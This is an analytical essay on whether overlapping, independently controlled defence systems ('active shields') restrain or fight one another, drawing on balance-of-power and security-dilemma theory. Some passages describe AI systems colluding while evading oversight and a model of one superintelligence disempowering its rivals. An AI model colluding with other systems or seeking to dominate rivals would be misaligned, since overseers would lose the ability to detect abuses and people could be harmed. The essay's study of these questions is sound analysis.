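# Whether Overlapping, Independently Controlled Defence Systems Check One Another or Collide

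## Separately controlled shields and the two outcomes predicted for them

An active shield is a deployed system that detects attacks and acts by itself to stop them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term in 1986 in writing about nanotechnology (the precise control of matter at the atomic scale). Writers who use the term mostly have in mind defence against weapons that a handful of people could make, such as an engineered virus or a swarm of insect-sized drones. Nobody has built a shield on the scale needed to stop such weapons.

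A system strong enough to stop such attacks anywhere could also attack anyone, so whoever directs it would have dangerous power over the people it protects. One proposed solution is to build several separately controlled shields that cover the same area, each able to stop the others. Some writers expect these shields to prevent one another's misuse, while others expect them to fight.

### What a shield does, and where a second one comes in

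A shield senses, classifies and acts. Its sensors collect data such as radar tracks, air samples from around laboratories or orders for strands of DNA. Software then separates signs of an attack from everything else. When it finds an attack, the shield sends, for example, an interceptor drone or a command that shuts down a machine to stop it.

A shield can fail to stop a real attack (a missed attack) or act against something harmless (a false strike). False strikes include action against another shield that was only doing its job. For a given quality of sensor and software, designers can usually reduce missed attacks only by making the shield act on weaker evidence, which causes more false strikes.

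A second shield over the same region uses its own sensors to record what happens at a laboratory and what the first shield does there. Its software also assesses threats separately, and may classify as harmless a DNA order that the first shield flagged. How much this second assessment helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. More attacks get through if both shields must agree before either acts, but if either may act alone, one false alarm is enough for a strike. The second shield can also become a target, because an interceptor in flight is the kind of fast, armed object that shields are built to detect.

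A similar problem could arise on a small scale in medicine. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) imagined microscopic machines that patrol the bloodstream for infections, and noted that white blood cells might engulf them even though both protect the same patient. They suggested that the machines display molecules that the body already accepts, much as a police officer wears a uniform. This remedy is weaker against an intelligent enemy, who can copy the identifying markers.

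A shield's controller is the state, company or other body that can direct it or change its rules. Shields have overlapping coverage when two or more of them can detect and act on the same events, including one another's actions. A rogue shield attacks what it is meant to protect, whether because its controller chose to, because somebody else captured it or because it malfunctioned.

### Two meanings of independence

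People who want several shields usually want them to be independent, a word with two easily confused meanings here. Independence of control means that different parties command the shields, so no single party can turn them all on the population. Statistical independence means that one shield's failure doesn't change the chance that the others will fail.

Suppose each of three shields misses one attack in ten (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, all three shields miss the same attack one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single shared weakness causes every miss, all three miss together one time in ten, and the extra shields add nothing to detection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or misleads several systems together.

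Divided ownership does not stop an attacker from taking over many systems at once. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that studies emerging technologies, warns that self-driving cars run on insecure operating systems, and that an adversary who took over millions of them could drive them into crowds. The cars would have many different owners, but one flaw in their shared software could still let an attacker take control of them all.

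Shields could have the same trouble if three governments hired three contractors whose separate programs all ran on the same operating system. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, call operating systems the easiest way into today's computers. They say engineers have known most of the techniques for building far more secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but a software industry worth trillions of dollars is already built on insecure systems, and few buyers will pay to start again. Three governments buying separately would face the same prices, so they would probably end up sharing components unless somebody made them do otherwise.

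Conversely, two shields can fail independently while under the same control. If one ministry ordered them from teams that never meet and that use different hardware, the shields might well fail at unrelated times, but both would still obey the same minister.

### Three shields and one laboratory

Suppose three neighbouring governments each control a shield, A, B and C, and each shield covers the whole region, including the borders. A moves a group of interceptors towards a laboratory in B's territory. A's government announces that the laboratory is assembling a pathogen, but it would announce this whether or not it was true.

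B's sensors detect armed foreign machines crossing the border and measure their number, speed and heading, but cannot detect their purpose. Interceptors sent to burn a vat of virus may fly the same route as interceptors sent to blind B's defences at the start of a war. B's government may know that the laboratory makes vaccines or, if the laboratory is private, may know nothing about it. It may also be running a weapons programme there, in which case it knows that A is right and has strong reason to deny it.

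C's sensors show the same tracks from further away. They also show B readying its interceptors, which looks to C like a second armed movement. C's government has no particular reason to believe B's account of the laboratory over A's.

| The truth about A | B and C stop the interceptors | B and C let them through |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest and right | The attack from the laboratory goes ahead, and B and C have struck an honest shield | A stops the attack |
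| A is honest and mistaken | The laboratory survives, at the cost of a strike on an honest shield | A makes a false strike on the laboratory |
| A is rogue | B and C contain it | A destroys its target and keeps its forces for the next one |

B's government must choose a column of the table before it knows which row applies. It can let the interceptors pass, block them or shoot them down. If it fears that they are only a first wave, it can also attack the rest of A before A attacks B. C's government must decide whether to join B, support A or wait. C could end up defending a weapons laboratory if it joins B early, but if it waits, B could fall and leave C to face A alone.

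An inspector with a few hours inside the laboratory would settle much of this, but a real attack may not leave that much time. A critic of active shields argued on the website Nanotechnology Now that there is no time to verify when a defence has to launch at once, and that a launch in error could kill millions.

### The case for mutual checking

Under the first prediction, B and C compare their records, conclude that A has no good reason to be there, and together turn the interceptors back. A's government can foresee this, so in most years it does not send them. The Foresight Institute chapter therefore calls for a "mutually suspicious" system, in which the other shields can overpower one that goes rogue, and Peterson and colleagues describe watchers that watch one another.

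This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to find a trustworthy controller. Each government can be selfish, and people are still protected so long as the other governments will not tolerate an abuse. If A commits one, however, B and C must meet demanding conditions. They have to notice the abuse, agree that it is one, and have more force between them than A has, so the protection fails if A has grown stronger than the two combined. C also has to act in time even if A has not harmed it. Theorists of international politics call this balancing, which means joining or arming against the party that threatens to dominate.

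### The case for collision

The second prediction is that the same overlap will lead the systems to collide. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper by Mark Gubrud from the late 1990s, gives the fullest version of this prediction. It argues that separately commanded armed forces within reach of each other could be drawn into an arms race and a war, even with no quarrel or ill will between them.

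Gubrud's mechanism depends mostly on how close enemy machines are to each other. When two fleets of small armed machines share an ocean or an orbit, each machine has an enemy close by. One side can send a coded order for all its machines to strike at the same instant. The other side may have programmed its machines to hit back automatically, but the warning cannot travel faster than light, and in practice it travels more slowly because machines need time to process it and pass it on. As both sides add machines, the distance between nearest enemies shrinks, so a strike takes less time to land and surprise is worth more. In Gubrud's account, denser forces therefore give each party a larger first-strike advantage, meaning a larger gain from attacking first instead of being attacked.

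Gubrud added a second pressure, from production. If factories can copy themselves, a rival that starts late falls behind by a factor of about two for every generation it misses. He thought that a generation might take as little as fifteen minutes, in which case a one-hour delay would leave the rival behind by about sixteen to one. He judged that a lead of only a few to one might be enough for a first strike to succeed.

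How far this applies to shields is debatable. Gubrud was writing about national forces armed for war, and about self-copying factories that do not exist. Shields with a fixed stock of interceptors and ordinary factories would face much less pressure to race. His point about distance is harder to dismiss, because overlapping coverage puts the shields in the position he describes. B cannot stop A's interceptors at the laboratory unless B's weapons can reach them, and weapons that can reach them may also be able to strike them first.

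Those who favour mutual checking accept part of this. Peterson and colleagues describe a "Hobbesian trap", in which no party wants a conflict but each has reason to strike first because it fears that another will. They write that they see no simple answer to it. They place the trap in the period before everyone has deployed, when one side might be ready ahead of its rivals. Gubrud's argument also applies after everyone has deployed, for as long as the forces stay intermingled. His remedy was a single international security regime, which is close to the concentration of power that separate shields are supposed to avoid.

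### Three forms of collision

"Collision" covers events with different causes. In the case of the laboratory, it could take these forms:

- **Deliberate attack out of fear.** B's government suspects that A is about to disarm it and strikes first. It may have classified every object in the sky correctly. The underlying trouble is what theorists call a security dilemma, a situation in which steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe.

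- **Mistaken attack.** B's software labels A's interceptors as hostile drones from some unknown group and shoots them down. Nobody in B's government wanted to fight A, and with better information nobody would have fired.

- **Conflicting commands to a third party.** An aircraft takes off from an airfield beside the laboratory. A orders it to land and B orders it to keep flying. The pilot can obey only one of them, and the other shield may then treat the aircraft as a threat, or move its own machines on the assumption that the pilot complied. Neither shield has attacked the other. A priority rule, fixed in advance, would tell the pilot which system to obey.

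Research on groups of AI agents uses a similar division. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, where agents share a goal and still fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, while conflict comes from the agents' incentives and can persist despite any amount of safety training. Both works concern software agents, not armed shields, but the point about remedies seems to apply to shields too. Recognition signals should reduce mistaken attacks, and a priority rule should help the pilot.

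The attack out of fear is harder to classify. The governments of A and B may both want to be left alone, so by their goals this looks like miscoordination. Yet if striking first brings an advantage, a shared recognition signal will not remove the temptation, since B's government already knows whose interceptors they are but does not know A's intentions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the related point that unequal information can produce either kind of failure.

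### Collusion

Both predictions assume that B and C will object when A goes rogue, but they might not. Suppose A's government wants the laboratory destroyed because a political opponent owns it. B's government lets the interceptors through and receives the same favour next year, and C's government ignores the attack in return for a trade deal. This is collusion, an agreement among controllers to overlook or share in abuses they were supposed to check. Because no shield fires on another, an outsider who counts clashes would see a peaceful system and might attribute the peace to mutual checking.

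Collusion can also be hard to detect from inside. A second *Institutional AI* paper (2026), on collusion between language models in markets, reviews work in which collusion can arise even among the overseers while each part complies with its own local rules. It also notes that harmful collusion is hard to tell from useful cooperation. Shields would soon face this problem, because B and C must exchange data and agree on joint action to check A, and their controllers could use the same channel to agree to do nothing.

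### Where the evidence has to come from

No region has ever lived under several active shields, and Peterson and colleagues put the most advanced nanotechnology decades away, so evidence has to come from things that resemble shields in some respect. Theories of international politics cover armed parties with no ruler above them, and reliability theory covers the value of spare parts that can fail together. Experiments have tested whether separately written programs make the same mistakes, and whether people attack first when they are afraid. Historical cases include states in a balance of power, divided armies and the missile defences of rival powers. The closest working systems are safety devices in aircraft, air defences in the same airspace and security programs on the same computer. They act at something like the speed a shield would need, but most of them operate under a common authority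 or common rules, which A, B and C may not have.

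## Balance-of-power theory on when armed controllers restrain one another

The hope that controllers B and C will restrain controller A resembles James Madison's argument in *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. Madison did not expect officials to be virtuous, so he wanted each branch of government to have legal means of resisting the others, and its members to have personal reasons for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also argued that members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and should not depend on another branch for their pay.

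Part of this applies directly to shields, since B's government can hardly check A if A pays for B's interceptors or chooses B's commanders. But Madison's branches were rivals inside one state, and he called such arrangements auxiliary precautions, which supplemented the primary control, the government's dependence on the people. A president who defies the legislature may also face courts, an election and officials who refuse an illegal order. A, B and C answer to no common court or electorate, so if A's government ignores B's objection, B has only its own forces and whatever help it can find.

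In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a standard modern statement of balance-of-power theory, Kenneth Waltz explained how restraint might arise among states that have no ruler above them and want to survive. He assumed little else about them. A state that grows much stronger than the rest threatens them, so they balance against it, even if none of them values the balance for its own sake. Waltz expected states to restore a balance after someone upset it, but he didn't claim that it would last. A fast attack could therefore destroy a city before other states restored the balance.

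Madison and Waltz also differ over what triggers resistance. Madison's officials resist when another branch encroaches on their constitutional rights, whereas Waltz's states resist when another state gains power. If A's government used its shield to kill its own dissidents, A might become no stronger against B and C, and they would then have no reason to fight under Waltz's theory, even though people want several shields partly to prevent this kind of abuse. B and C might still act if they took the killings as a sign that they were next. Otherwise, the theory covers only how controllers protect themselves from one another.

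Madison doubted that armed rivals would restrain one another without a government. He wrote that in a state of nature, even the strong are unsure enough of their own position to accept a government that protects everybody.

### Counting the forces against a rogue

B and C also need enough combined strength. Suppose stopping a rogue shield takes one and a half times its strength. That ratio and the shares in the table are invented.

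| Shares of total strength | Which shield goes rogue | Strength needed to stop it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shields with a third each | Any | 50% | Both others |
| Six shields with a sixth each | Any | 25% | Two of the other five |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | The largest | 60% | All three others |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | One of the smaller ones | 30% | The largest alone, or both of the other small ones |
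| Five shields with 20% each | Any | 30% | Two of the other four |

If stopping a rogue shield takes one and a half times its strength, any two equal shields can stop a third, and each additional shield is one more that can stay out without letting the rogue win. Unequal shares are a bigger problem. The others cannot stop a shield with more than 40% of the total strength, because they hold less than 60% and would need more than that. If stopping a rogue took three times its strength, the limit would fall to 25%, and three equal shields could not check one another.

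Madison had the same difficulty with the legislature, which he thought would always be the strongest branch of a republic. He proposed dividing it into houses elected in different ways and strengthening the executive. Similarly, the shield with 40% could be split into two separately controlled shields of 20%, as in the last row of the table. Madison's readers could adopt such a division by vote because they were founding a state, but a controller that already holds 40% would have to consent to it, or the other three would have to force it, which they can do only if they all agree.

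The table shows which controllers are able to stop a rogue, but not how likely they are to act. If each controller is 80% likely to act, and they decide independently, three equal shields stop a rogue 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), six equal shields stop one more than 99% of the time, and the three small shields stop the large one only 51% of the time. Real controllers would not decide independently, though, because each would want to know what the others were going to do. A government that doubted its neighbours' willingness to act would have good reason not to act itself.

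A controller that joins the rogue does more harm than one that stays out. If one of the other five joins, the pair has a third of all the strength, and three of the remaining four must oppose it to stop it. If two join, the remaining three cannot win.

### Which parties survive in the formal model

Political scientists have generalised this arithmetic. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that national leaders want as many resources as possible but also care about their country's survival, which tempers that aim. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, in the 1989 book chapter *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, gave their game a single explicit rule, that any player can overcome a weaker adversary. A coalition therefore wins if it holds more than half of all resources.

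Niou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable when no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. Resources are stable when the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. A system can be stable when resources are not, so a state may keep its sovereignty and still lose much of its wealth and power.

Their central result turns on whether a party is "essential", meaning that it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. In the basic model essential parties survive, and the others can expect to lose everything. Size alone doesn't settle which parties are essential. Take a small shield with 10% of the total:

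- If the others hold 45%, 25% and 20%, the small shield is essential. The largest cannot win alone, but with the small one it has 55%.
- If the others hold 35%, 30% and 25%, any two of them already have a majority, and no single one reaches a majority by adding the small shield. It is inessential, and the others can divide it up.

Essential parties survive by giving up part of their share. In the first case, suppose the controllers with 45% and 25% threaten the one with 20%. The threatened controller can give 5 points to the largest, which then has exactly half. The largest cannot defeat the other three together, since they also have half, and none of them will help it gain more, because it could then defeat them all. It has gained as much as the others could safely allow, without a fight. In the second case, the smallest controller cannot make this offer, because even all 10 of its points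 would not bring any other controller to half.

This result answers the claim that selfish armed parties must end up under a single master, but it depends on the strong assumptions that the parties know one another's strength and that the larger force is certain to win. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, a later version of the theory without any outside enforcement of agreements, treats power as a resource that parties can divide as finely as they like. In the working paper *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook claim only that a balance of power ensures sovereignty in "at least one world", which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

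Shields don't fit the model's assumptions well. A controller may be unable to give away five points of strength if most of its strength lies in one network of sensors, and it may not know whether a rival has 45% or 52%. The definition of success is also a problem, because B's government would count as a survivor even if it appeased A by handing over a province and everyone living in it.

### Leaving the job to others, or joining the strong

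Six equal shields looked much safer than three, but part of that advantage may disappear once each controller notices that the others can stop a rogue without it. Suppose that a controller that acts against a rogue loses 1, through spent interceptors and the risk of retaliation, and that every controller gains 5 if the rogue is stopped, including those that did nothing. Each of the five remaining controllers would then prefer that two others act, because it would gain 5 without losing 1.

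If they cannot agree on who acts, there is one equilibrium (a pattern in which nobody gains by changing only its own choice) where each acts about 55% of the time and they stop the rogue about 87% of the time. In another equilibrium nobody acts, because acting alone achieves nothing. With only three shields, neither B nor C can leave the job to the other, and each has reason to act if it trusts that the other will too.

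Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable than a world with several, partly because with two it is clear who must respond to whom. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), added that systems of several powers can fail in opposite ways, depending on what leaders believe about attack and defence. Leaders who think defence is strong tend to leave the fighting to others, expecting the aggressor to exhaust itself first. Leaders who think attack is strong fear that losing an ally would expose them, so they bind themselves to it and follow it into wars the ally need not have fought.

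Either could happen with shields. If C's government expected B to hold out for weeks, it could save its interceptors and leave the fighting to B. If it expected B to fall within an hour, it might link its shield to B's, so that an attack on either set off both. C would then never abandon B, but a mistaken attack by B on A's interceptors would put C at war too. Because shields act so fast, a controller is probably more likely to be drawn into an ally's war than to leave the ally to fight alone, though one that thinks it is out of range may still wait.

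C could also side with A, the stronger controller, for protection and a share of the winnings, or because it thinks resistance is hopeless. Waltz expected weaker states, if free to choose, to join the weaker side. But Robert Powell modelled alignment among three states in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and found no general tendency to join the weaker side. A designer of a system of shields therefore can't assume that C will join B just because A is stronger.

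### Attacks that nobody can punish

The expectation of later punishment may alone be enough to restrain A's controller. Suppose A's government would gain 10 from an attack that went unpunished and lose 40 if the others punished it. The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment passes 20%. Shields that keep watch could raise the chance well above that, particularly for large plots, because each extra machine involved and each extra person who knows makes discovery more likely.

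That reasoning holds only if the victims survive. If A's first blow has a 90% chance of disabling both rivals, the chance of punishment is at most 10%, and A gains on average from attacking (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5) even if everybody knows who did it. The reasoning also assumes a bounded area that the others can watch. A controller with factories deep underground or in space could build forces that its rivals never count, or a weapon that none of their defences is designed to counter.

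Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, built a model of the timing. They wanted to know whether one artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would come to dominate all others, or whether several would coexist. In the simplest version, the first system able to do so prepares an attack that permanently disempowers any rival without a defence. A second system reaches the same stage later and starts preparing its defence. The first one prevails if

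attack time < lag + defence time.

The defender has to make up its lag, so it can lose even if defending is as quick as attacking. In one worked example, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the probability of a single winner is about 0.3%. The time each system takes to become capable does not affect the comparison, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

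For shields that already exist, the lag would be the delay between A starting work on a new way to disable its rivals and B starting work on the answer. Its length depends a good deal on how soon B finds out, so there is a case for letting controllers inspect one another's laboratories as well as their skies. The model shows when B would be helpless, but it leaves out retaliation and assumes a defence is either ready in time or not, so it doesn't show whether A would choose to attack.

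Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still lean towards having several superintelligences. If each has a one in ten chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably would not share them, whereas roughly a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. They concede that a long war among the AIs could kill human bystanders. The coalition arithmetic also suggests that friendly systems with a tenth of the strength could not stop the rest by force, so they would need the unfriendly ones to be at odds with each other or willing to bargain.

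### Bribing the watchers

B and C may have the strength and warning time they need and still do nothing because A has paid them. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) studied a similar problem, in which self-interested regulators may make private deals with the firm they oversee. A government can prevent such deals by paying regulators at least as much for honesty as they would get from the bribe. They showed that dividing tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators can loosen this requirement and leave society better off.

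A simplified example shows why dividing the information could help. Suppose a secret weapons programme is worth 10 to A's government if no evidence comes out, 4 if either a shipping record or a set of air samples comes out, and nothing if both do. A single inspector who holds both can charge the government up to 10 for silence.

Now suppose B holds only the shipping record and C only the air samples, and neither knows what the other has found. B's silence is worth 6 to A if C is also silent (10 − 4), but only 4 if C publishes. B can therefore ask for at most 4 if it wants A to accept in either case. The same goes for C, so the bribes total at most 8. Rewards totalling slightly more than 8 would keep both honest, whereas keeping the single inspector honest would have cost more than 10.

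Laffont and Martimort found that the result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of moves change, so long as the regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. If B were bolder, it might ask for 6 and get it whenever C had nothing to publish.

If B and C can bargain with each other, the gain may disappear. They can pool their evidence, demand a joint bribe of 10 and split it, which puts them in the same position as the single inspector. They would have to trust each other, since either could take the bribe and then publish for the reward. That is an obstacle for strangers who deal once, but governments that meet every month can punish a partner who breaks the bargain, and controllers planning joint action against A would have to meet often.

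Designers face an awkward choice over whether to let B and C exchange records, because the records they need to check A also let them work out what their joint silence is worth. It might help if each had to publish its evidence, or lodge it with outsiders, before the two could talk. Even then, they would need a reward for honesty. Laffont and Martimort's regulators work under a government that can set their rewards, but A, B and C have no such authority above them. B's reward for exposing A would have to come from its own greater safety or from other states.

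Separation also has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled two regulators of one firm, with one moving first and the other responding. Compared with a single regulator, the firm kept less of the extra profit from its private information, but the economy used its resources less efficiently. Martimort attributed the use of several regulators to governments' limited ability to commit to future policy. A vaccine laboratory under several shields could face similar inefficiency if each controller added restrictions without accounting for the others'.

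The number of controllers may matter more than how hard each is to win over. With three equal shields, B and C must both act to stop A, so A needs to win over only one of them. With six, any two of the other five can stop A, so A has to win over four. Madison similarly wanted to guard against corrupt majorities by having so many separate interests in society that a majority could seldom unite except for justice and the general good. Variety matters as well as number, because if the other governments all depend on A for trade, A could win them all over with one threat to cut it off.

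## Security-dilemma theory on when a defence looks like a threat

Suppose B and C are strong enough to stop A, refuse bribes and will act in time. A's government then has two neighbours that could defeat it together. It may trust the people who govern them today, but it can't know who will govern them in ten years, so it buys more interceptors. B and C notice and buy more too.

John Herz named this pattern the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought it arose wherever groups lived side by side with no authority above them, even if they all wanted only safety. The historian Herbert Butterfield made a similar point in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published the same year. He said that historians looking back on a war often find each side was half in the right, though people at the time saw only the enemy's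 sins.

According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield argued in a 1951 book that leaders had no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, and thought that leaders who understood the security dilemma could at least soften it.

### The stag hunt as a first-strike game

The fullest account of what makes the security dilemma better or worse is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), which begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap the stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay should chase the rabbit, and voicing his doubt gives them a reason to leave too.

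The same order of preferences can be written as a simple game between A and B, with invented payoffs. Each gets 3 if both hold fire and 1 if both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 2 and its victim gets 0. Let p be B's estimate of the chance that A will strike. Holding fire gives B an average of 3(1 − p), and striking gives it 2(1 − p) + p. B does better by holding fire as long as p is below 1/2.

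Now suppose surprise attacks work better, so that a lone striker gets 2.8. B still likes peace best, but holding fire is better only while p is below 1/6. If B thinks one government in ten is an aggressor that will strike regardless, it still does better to hold fire. If it also thinks one in ten of the peaceful governments will strike out of fear, the chance of an attack rises to 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and B does better to strike. A's government can reason the same way about B.

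Jervis put most weight on what the victim loses. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the game, suppose B's shield would survive a surprise attack well enough to leave B with 0.8 instead of 0. The limit on p then rises from 1/6 back to 1/2, even though a lone striker still gets 2.8.

### The objection, premise by premise

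Critics of mutual checking can put their central objection as an argument:

1. A shield that can stop a rogue shield can also disable an honest one.
2. No controller can verify what another controller intends.
3. Each controller must therefore plan against what the other shields could do, whatever their controllers say.
4. So each will treat the others' power to check it as a threat, and will arm against it or strike first.

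Weapons able to stop a rogue shield would also work on one that is behaving as intended. Peterson and colleagues want the system to take "immediate physical action against malfunctioning watchers", which requires weapons that could also be used against watchers that are working properly.

How much harm those weapons could do depends on where they stop the rogue. Fixed guns around the laboratory in B's territory could shoot down A's interceptors as they arrived, whether A was honest or not, but they couldn't reach A's bases, so A's defences would survive. But if A's government turned its shield on its own dissidents, B could protect them only with weapons that reach into A, which are the kind other governments have most reason to fear.

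Strength matters as well as reach. If disabling a shield takes one and a half times its strength, B alone can't disable an equally strong A, so A's government has to fear only B and C together. That may not reassure it much, because mutual checking depends on the others being ready to join forces against one, and Jervis thought the dilemma insoluble where each state fears that many others will join any attack on it.

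Jervis accepted that even perfect inspection could not guarantee how a government would behave later, since leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. An automated defence system may be easier to predict than a government, because outsiders could examine its software and test how it classifies targets. But its controller can change the rules after the inspection. Inspection is therefore mostly useful for giving outsiders warning of a change, which helps a lot if the change takes months but very little if it takes one software update.

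The argument that governments plan for the worst because they cannot verify each other's intentions is weaker. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, though neither could be certain of the other's future intentions. How far a government plans against another's capabilities depends on what it would lose by misjudging the other's intentions. In the game, B can accept a 20% chance of attack when its limit is 1/2, but not when it is 1/6.

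Governments can also make the problem worse by overlooking how they appear to others. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured a Senate committee that only an aggressor had cause to fear the NATO treaty, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Jervis pointed out that anyone who reasons this way will take an objection as proof of guilt. A's government, sure of its own honesty, might likewise treat B's protest about the interceptors as evidence that the laboratory makes weapons. *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (Quincy Institute, 2022) similarly argues that NATO's assurances to Russia may be accurate and still fail to convince Moscow.

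That example is disputable because a government bent on conquest would also claim to be afraid. Jervis warned against assuming that every threatening state is acting out of fear. British leaders who wanted to avoid another needless war treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, with disastrous results. The dilemma can also arise without anyone making a mistake. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes it as the rational foundation for a spiral of competition between states that seek only security.

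### Jervis's two variables and four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

He split the advantage into two parts, one of which is cost. Suppose each side can offset a dollar of the other's spending on attack with 50 cents. If A adds $100 million, B adds $50 million, A answers with $25 million, and the race ends after the two have spent about $200 million between them. If each side instead needs $1.50 to offset a dollar, the purchases rise from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million, and keep rising until one side runs out of money.

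The other part is whether striking first with existing forces brings an advantage. Jervis drew attention to where weapons are vulnerable. Missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground tempt both sides to strike first, because the owner must use them before losing them and the enemy can destroy them in one attack. Missiles that are easy to destroy only in flight don't create this pressure. By the same reasoning, identical interceptors endanger peace more when parked in the open at three known airfields than when scattered among buried shelters.

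Putting the two variables together gives four worlds. The table places the three shields in each.

| | Outsiders can't tell offence from defence | Outsiders can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | A, B and C buy the same interceptors whatever they intend, and in a crisis each gains by striking early. | B can buy plainly defensive equipment, and A can recognise it as such. A surprise attack could still succeed, so all three watch one another nervously. |
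| **Defence has the advantage** | A's purchases worry B, but B can restore its safety with a smaller purchase and has time to think. | B can protect itself without alarming A or C, and a controller that builds weapons for attack gives itself away. |

Jervis thought most periods of history resembled the bottom left of the table, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies that defend can also attack. He placed Europe before 1914 near the top left, based on what its leaders believed.

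Shields that check one another would probably also start near the top left of Jervis's table. They need mobile interceptors that can cross borders, and Gubrud's argument about closely mixed forces suggests that a surprise attack would have an advantage. In theory, A, B and C could reach the safest world by each ringing their own cities with fixed guns. Jervis's model of a purely defensive weapon is one that keeps others out but cannot enter their land, such as a fort or a fixed gun. None of the three would then have much to fear from the others, but B and C could no longer stop anything A did at home.

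The bottom left may be a better aim for people who want the shields to check one another. Suppose each shield were so dispersed and well protected that B and C could wear A down over several weeks but could not disarm it in an hour. A's government would have less reason to strike first out of fear, and B and C could still end a long campaign of abuse. However, they could not act in time to prevent a single attack that destroyed a city in a morning.

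### Weapons, postures, rules and targets

Distinguishability can refer to a shield's weapons, its posture (where the weapons are and how ready they are), its rules or its permitted targets. A shield might be distinguishable in one of these respects but not in another.

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament conferences between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Jervis thought this too pessimistic, since most delegations could agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. But his own examples show how much depends on the setting. Anti-aircraft missiles can be used only once enemy aircraft arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles to cover its troops. Even immovable defences can help an aggressor. According to Churchill,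 the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once fortifications on Germany's western border kept France out, the countries of central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies.

B may learn more from A's posture. For example, A could store its long-range interceptors without fuel, a day from launch, and let B keep cameras in the building. The quantity of A's arms is also evidence. In January 1939, Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked what the further arms were for.

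Unlike a fort, a shield runs on software, so A could publish a rule that its interceptors cross a border only with C's consent, or that they target only machines that copy themselves. B would need proof that A was running the published code, and A could still replace it. Jervis hoped that distinguishable weapons would give early warning because weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. A might need a year to build new hardware and a day to move interceptors, but it could change a list of targets in a second. Published rules could therefore show B that A currently means no harm, but B might get no warning before that changes.

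Targets also raise a problem that Jervis identified in nuclear strategy. Neither superpower could protect its cities, and fear of retaliation kept each from attacking. A weapon aimed at cities therefore counted as defensive, since its owner could credibly use it only in reply to an attack. But a system that protected cities was threatening, because it might let its owner attack without being punished. This was one rationale for the treaty limiting missile defences. Shields could create the same problem. If fear of B and C restrains A, any improvement in A's ability to protect itself weakens that restraint, even if A adds no weapon that can leave its territory.

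Missile submarines partly eased the security dilemma. Jervis noted that their missiles were of little use for finding and sinking other missile submarines, so either side could build more without forcing the other to respond. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could choose not to build the separate equipment for hunting submarines. The equivalent for shields would be interceptors that work against drones and pathogens but not against other shields. These could defend people against small groups but could not stop a rogue shield.

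### One shield finished before the others

So far A's and B's shields have been equally ready. Suppose instead that A's shield works now and B's is six months from completion. During those months, A can attack without fear of a simultaneous attack from B. If attacking is worth 2.8 to A and lasting peace is worth 3, A's decision depends on what it expects B to do once B's shield is ready. Let q be the chance that B will later make a surprise attack that leaves A with 0. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − q) to A, which is less than 2.8 if q is above 1/15.

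If both shields were finished, A would hold fire until it put the chance of attack at 1/6. While B is still building, A would strike at less than half that probability. B's government can work this out, so it may hide its progress or try to sabotage A's shield just before completion. Hiding would make A more suspicious, and the danger would begin before either side had deployed anything.

Peterson and colleagues concede that they have no simple answer to such fears, but they propose that the parties deploy their shields simultaneously. Engineers could model the systems well before anyone could build them, so the parties would have time to design the shields openly and commit publicly to a joint release. This would remove the window if everyone kept to it. The leading party would have to leave its finished shield switched off while the others caught up, and the others would need some way to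 check that it had.

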